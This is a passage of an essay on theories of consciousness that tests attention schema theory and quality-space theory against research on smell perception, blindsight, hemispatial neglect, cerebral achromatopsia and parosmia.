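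An experiment by Li and colleagues, which Young and colleagues discuss, is a harder case for quality-space theory. People learned through conditioning to tell apart two mirror-image molecules that had smelled identical to them, but their ratings of how pleasant, strong and familiar the molecules were did not change. Young and colleagues reply that the two molecules now produce different qualities without people being aware of the difference. Their reply is consistent, but it means that for smell, as for colour, a map of what people can tell apart may not match how things seem to them.

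### Naming, learning and liking

People are bad at naming even familiar smells. Most names for smells refer to sources, such as coffee or roses. *A Critique of Olfactory Objects* warns against confusing a smell with its source, since a perfumer can make an apple smell from molecules that real apples need not contain. Coffee illustrates the simplicity task. It gives off many kinds of molecule, but the woman in the kitchen smells one thing and can say little about it except that it smells of coffee. As with colour, limited access explains this better than the idea that the smell has no parts.

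People who name odours poorly may still perceive an underlying order among them. In experiments that Young and colleagues review, American, French and Vietnamese students sorted odours into similar groups, although these differed from the groups they made when sorting the odours' names. But *Odor quality profile is partially influenced by verbal cues* (2019) found that words can alter the qualities people report.

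Learning changes the map as well. Wine experts can tell apart smells that novices confuse, and Young and colleagues attribute this mainly to practice rather than vocabulary. Learning can also make people worse at telling two odours apart, as happens when they often smell the two mixed together. Because past experience matters too, a complete list of someone's receptors would not be enough to predict how coffee smells to her.

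Pleasantness is often considered the most basic dimension of smell, and colour has no close equivalent. *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences* cites an estimate that the identity of the molecule explains about 41% of the variation in how pleasant people find odours, differences between individuals 54%, and culture 6%. The average rating is therefore a poor guide to any one person's experience. Pleasantness also makes a swap of qualities harder to hide, because people take smaller sniffs of unpleasant odours, starting about 150 milliseconds after the smell arrives. If coffee smelled of sewage to somebody, her sniffing would probably reveal it before she described the smell. A realist could still imagine a person to whom coffee has some unfamiliar smell that is just as pleasant as the usual one and has the same similarities to other smells.

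### The attention schema and the smell of coffee

As with colour, attention schema theory could explain awareness of a smell, which quality-space theory leaves to a separate theory. Suppose the coffee boils over and its smell draws the woman's attention away from her apple. Her olfactory model now represents the smell, and her attention schema represents her as having mentally taken hold of it.

Her attention schema may differ from the one she had for the apple. She directed her attention to the apple on purpose, whereas the smell caught it. A smell also usually lacks the definite location that an apple has. These differences might help explain why smelling seems unlike looking, but they can't explain why coffee smells different from burnt toast, because the smell of burnt toast could catch her attention just as suddenly and be just as hard to locate.

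The attention schema is supposed to represent how strongly a smell pulls at attention, but that strength doesn't determine whether a person enjoys the smell. Disgusting and delicious smells can both be hard to ignore.

The olfactory model therefore has to supply everything specific to coffee, as the visual model did for red. Graziano can rely on an account of colour vision that has predicted new experiences, but olfactory science has not yet established the dimensions along which smells vary. Androstenone shows how little the attention schema could add. If two people attend to the same piece of pork containing it, and the pork smells sickening to one and faintly sweet to the other, their attention schemas can still be identical except for whose attention they describe.

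## Patients who lose colour, awareness or normal smell

If sensory models supply the quality of an experience and the attention schema supplies the awareness, brain damage should sometimes remove one and leave the other. A patient whose visual model has lost its colours should still say she is aware of everything she sees. A patient whose attention schema has failed should be able to sort red apples from green ones while denying that she sees any apples. Neurologists have described clear cases of lost colour with awareness intact, but patients who have lost only awareness are much harder to find.

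### GY's blind field

The blindsight patient GY had a serious traffic accident when he was eight. Bleeding in his brain led to the loss of almost all of his left primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the right half of the visual field. As Phillips recounts in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), GY says he has lost all vision to his right and used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. When researchers flashed a bright white spot in most parts of his right visual field, he consistently failed to report it. But if they insist on an answer, he can tell which way something there is moving, and in some conditions he is almost always right.

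Attention also works in GY's blind field. In *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz asked him to judge the orientation of things he said he couldn't see. He answered faster, and no less accurately, when a cue had directed his attention to the right place. They concluded that attention may be necessary for awareness but is not enough.

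Graziano and Webb want their theory to explain what patients like GY have lost. On their account, GY's brain attends to the moving object, but its model of attention leaves this out. He should therefore control this attention badly, as with the masked spots. He benefits from the cue, so he has some control, but a proper test would compare how steady his attention is in the blind and sighted halves of his vision.

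The location of GY's damage fits this account poorly. He lost part of his visual cortex, where the theory places the visual model, rather than the temporoparietal junction, where Graziano's group has looked for the attention schema. A defender could say that the schema registers attention to something only when the visual signal is strong enough, and that the routes bypassing the primary visual cortex carry too weak a signal. That is plausible, but it would mean that GY's loss of awareness begins with a loss of vision.

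### How much vision blindsight leaves

Schurger and Graziano argue that blindsight removes far more than consciousness. A patient may guess the orientation of a bar better than chance but be unable to tell a square from a rectangle, or a tree from a car. Some patients may not respond at all unless somebody prompts them to guess.

Colour in the blind field seems just as limited. *Residual processing of chromatic signals in the absence of a geniculostriate projection*, by Barbur, Sahraie and colleagues, describes a person who could use colour signals to tell targets apart there. But *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, an exchange between Phillips and Block, cites a finding that another patient, DB, matched coloured things only by wavelength. An apple looks red to most people in both daylight and lamplight, although the light reaching their eyes differs. DB's blind field lacked even a basic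 form of this constancy. Sorting lights by wavelength is much less than representing the colour of a surface, so blindsight is weak evidence that the redness of an apple can survive without awareness.

Phillips goes further and argues that blindsight patients are conscious of what they discriminate. He thinks their vision is so poor and strange that they are unwilling to call it seeing. Suppose an empty screen produces a signal of strength 1 in a patient's brain and a flash produces a signal of strength 3, but the patient says "I saw something" only when the signal exceeds 5. He will deny seeing anything in either case, but if he has to choose which of two moments contained the flash, he can still pick the one with the stronger signal. That signal may have been faintly conscious.

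Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, but concluded from a further experiment that GR's vision was conscious but severely degraded. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025) reports on eight patients with blindness from brain damage. All eight at least occasionally reported seeing or sensing something in the blind area, and one was "confident about color but not shape".

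Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that Phillips can explain some studies, but maintain that patients' awareness is still worse than we would expect from their performance. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence of this sort. When experimenters adjust a task so that patients do equally well in both halves of their vision, the patients still report awareness only in the sighted half. GY could also do a task when asked for the correct answer, but fell to chance when asked for the opposite one, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. If he could use the information only so inflexibly, he is unlikely to have been conscious of it in the normal way. The safest conclusion is that blindsight greatly reduces both vision and awareness, and probably reduces awareness more.

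GY does sometimes report something, saying "it is more an awareness but you don't see it". Derrien and colleagues describe "blindsense", in which patients can feel that something has appeared in the blind area but can't discriminate anything about it. About half of the patients in one group had it, though its existence is still debated. Attention schema theory can make good sense of these reports. If the schema represents a person as having mentally taken hold of something, but the visual model has almost no information about what it is, that person should report this kind of awareness, with hardly any quality.

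### Neglect

Patients with hemispatial neglect are unaware of one side of space, but Graziano and Webb note that they still show signs of processing things there. The location of the damage fits the theory better here, since researchers have linked neglect to the temporoparietal junction. But neglect is also a disorder of attention. If a patient can't attend to the apple on her left, that is enough to explain why she is unaware of it, and her attention schema may be describing her attention correctly. Neglect would support the theory much more strongly if a patient attended to the apple as much as she would if it were on her good side and still denied being aware of it.

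### MS and the loss of colour

People with cerebral achromatopsia lose colour vision because of damage to the cortex, although their cones still work. Many say they see the world in shades of grey. *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* (Chadwick, Heywood and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the best-studied patients, MS, who had a suspected viral infection of the brain in 1970, at the age of 22. He can still see fine detail. At 67 he took a test in which people arrange coloured chips in order of hue, and his error score was 1,268. Someone of his age with normal vision would score between 170 and 195, and arranging the chips at random gives about 1,200. He had scored 1,245 in an earlier test, so his colour vision had not recovered.

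MS's brain still uses wavelength. If a shape differs from its background only in colour, he sees the shape consciously and without effort, but he can't tell the two colours apart. Heywood and Kentridge, in *Achromatopsia, color vision and cortex*, add that achromatopsic patients can see movement that only colour differences reveal. An earlier paper, *Cortical Color Blindness is Not "Blindsight for Color"*, rejects the comparison some scientists had made between the condition and blindsight. MS sees the shape without its colour, whereas someone with blindsight has to guess about a shape they can't consciously see.

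Kentridge, Heywood and Cowey (2004), in *Chromatic edges, surfaces and constancies in cerebral achromatopsia*, tested whether MS could tell apart borders made from different pairs of colours. He could, even when the two colours in each pair were equally bright, but not when a sharp change in brightness masked the border. In a simple display, what anyone sees depends largely on the contrast at a nearby border. In a more complex display, people with normal vision combine the contrasts at many borders to work out the colour of each surface, which MS apparently can't do. The researchers think this failure is closely related to his lack of colour experience.

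In Graziano's terms, MS's visual model can no longer assign a colour to the apple's surface. He would be aware of the apple and see where it ends and a leaf of equal brightness begins, but he couldn't say that the apple was red and the leaf green. His case also challenges Churchland's view that colour sensations are patterns of activity in opponent neurons. Signals that compare the cones' responses evidently still reach MS's cortex, so activity in the early opponent neurons can't be enough for colour sensation. The later areas where Brouwer and Heeger found hues in their proper order are better candidates.

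MS has lost much more than colour. He is blind in the left half of his vision, can't recognise faces and has trouble recognising objects. When Chadwick and colleagues showed him photographs of glasses of milky tea, he said that some looked "more like beer than water". They asked him to rank the glasses by milkiness and by strength, and scored his rankings from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse. He averaged 0.26 for milkiness and −0.53 for strength, so he tended to rank strong tea as weak. Three people with normal vision saw the same pictures in black and white and averaged between 0.77 and 0.97. MS's experience therefore differs from a normal person's in more than its lack of colour.

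Such wide damage is common. *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* cites 83 patients with impaired colour vision from brain damage, of whom 88% had also lost part of their visual field and 72% had trouble recognising faces. Colour loss can also occur with fewer other deficits. *Cerebral Achromatopsia Secondary to Posterior Cerebral Artery Stroke* (2026) describes a 68-year-old man who saw only greys after a stroke but had no gap in his visual field. He also struggled to name objects at first, but he recovered this ability without regaining his colour vision.

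### When coffee smells foul

In parosmia, familiar smells become distorted and usually disgusting. It often begins two or three months after an infection takes away a person's sense of smell, as the sense starts to return. In *High sulfur and nitrogen foods are the main triggers of parosmia*, Volpi, Hirata and colleagues (2026) surveyed 102 people with parosmia, nearly all of whom developed it after COVID-19. Onion was the most common trigger, at 69%, and about half named coffee. Roughly 70% said things smelled of sewage.

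Parker, Kelly and Gane (2022), in *Insights into the molecular triggers of parosmia based on gas chromatography olfactometry*, looked for the molecules that trigger parosmia. They used a machine to separate the aroma of instant coffee into its components, which 29 people with parosmia and 15 without sniffed one at a time and described. Those with parosmia detected about 20 smells on average, compared with 37 for the others, and only about six of the 20 were distorted.

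The researchers identified 15 trigger molecules, most of which contain sulphur or nitrogen and which people can smell in tiny amounts. The most frequent trigger was 2-furanmethanethiol, which people without parosmia said smelled of coffee or popcorn. Of the 24 people with parosmia who detected it, 20 called it a trigger, and many could describe it only as "disgusting" or "new coffee" because it was unlike anything they had smelled before. Another potent molecule in coffee, damascenone, smelled jammy and fruity to both groups.

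Parker and colleagues found that single molecules were enough to disgust patients with parosmia, and that some patients who detected as many smells as healthy people still had distortions. An earlier explanation, that patients miss many of coffee's ingredients and so smell an incomplete mixture, is therefore only partly true. The leading explanation is that smell neurons growing back after an infection connect to the wrong places in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive their signals. Scientists have observed this in mice but not yet in people, and random miswiring would not explain why the same few molecules cause distortions for so many patients. Brain scans suggest that areas involved in disgust and in judging how pleasant odours are also respond differently in people with parosmia. Parker and colleagues think the problem starts at least partly in the lining of the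 nose, but Volpi and colleagues still describe the mechanism as poorly understood.

Whatever the mechanism, parosmia changes the quality of a smell while the person remains aware of it, and often distressed by it. It is more informative than an inverted spectrum because the same person has smelled coffee before and after the change and can report the difference. The similarities she perceives between smells have changed too. Some patients could no longer distinguish two of the trigger molecules, and coffee may now seem closer to sewage than to toast. As with androstenone, none of this requires a difference in the attention schema.

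We shouldn't take the word "sewage" too literally, because Volpi and colleagues offered it to people in a list of options. *Partial Recovery of Anosmia Since Childhood With Acquired Parosmia* (2026) describes a patient who had been unable to smell since childhood, then developed parosmia and called the new smells faecal. The paper suggests that the patient had learned the word from other people and used it to express disgust, not to compare the smells with a remembered one.

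### Does separate machinery supply quality and awareness?

Graziano's division of labour fits these four conditions as follows:

| Condition | What patients report | What would be at fault | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Nothing, or a vague presence, in part of the visual field | The attention schema, but also the visual model | Primary visual cortex |
| Neglect | Nothing on one side of space | The attention schema, attention itself or both | Areas including the temporoparietal junction |
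| Achromatopsia | A world without colour | The visual model | Later visual areas |
| Parosmia | Familiar smells that have turned foul | The olfactory model | Probably the lining of the nose, perhaps also the brain |

Achromatopsia and parosmia are good evidence that sensory systems determine the quality of experience. But the sensory areas might also produce awareness, so these conditions don't show that something else does. According to recurrent processing theory, which Derrien and colleagues discuss, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas without any awareness, and conscious vision arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, including the primary visual cortex. On this view, MS lost colour and the awareness of colour together, and he is still aware of shapes because the areas that process them still work. The theory also explains directly why damage to the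 primary visual cortex should remove awareness, which attention schema theory does not. It has more trouble explaining GY's vague awareness of things he can't see.

Deciding between these readings would require a patient whose visual system represents colour normally but who isn't aware of it. The closest may be the man described by Carota and Calabrese (2013) in *The achromatic 'philosophical zombie', a syndrome of cerebral achromatopsia with color anopsognosia*. After strokes on both sides of his brain, he said that his vision was colourless. But according to Discover's *The colorful case of the philosophical zombie*, when he was shown several hundred circles in 12 colours, he named most of the colours correctly, whereas guessing would have been right about 9% of the time. This looks like colour quality without awareness. However, he was more confident when he was right, so he had some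 access to the information. He may have had a faint experience of colour that he didn't think worth calling colour. Attention schema theory would also have to explain why his schema included the circles but left out their colour.

All of this evidence comes from a few unusual people. GY, for example, was injured as a child, and his brain has since formed new connections between visual areas. The evidence also depends on what patients say, and some people with damaged colour vision don't notice that anything is wrong.

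Attention schema theory predicts a more striking patient than any of these, one who has lost only her attention schema. Like Graziano and Webb's robot before they gave it a model of attention, she could describe the apple but would have nothing to say about being aware of it, or of the smell of coffee, or of her own thoughts. She would also control her attention badly. A neurologist could hardly miss these symptoms. By contrast, Schurger and Graziano point out that doctors couldn't diagnose a patient who had lost experience alone, since she would answer every question as before, and that no known brain damage has had this effect. If no patient has lost only her attention schema, the brain may have no separate attention schema, or the schema may be so entwined with attention that an injury can't destroy one without the other.
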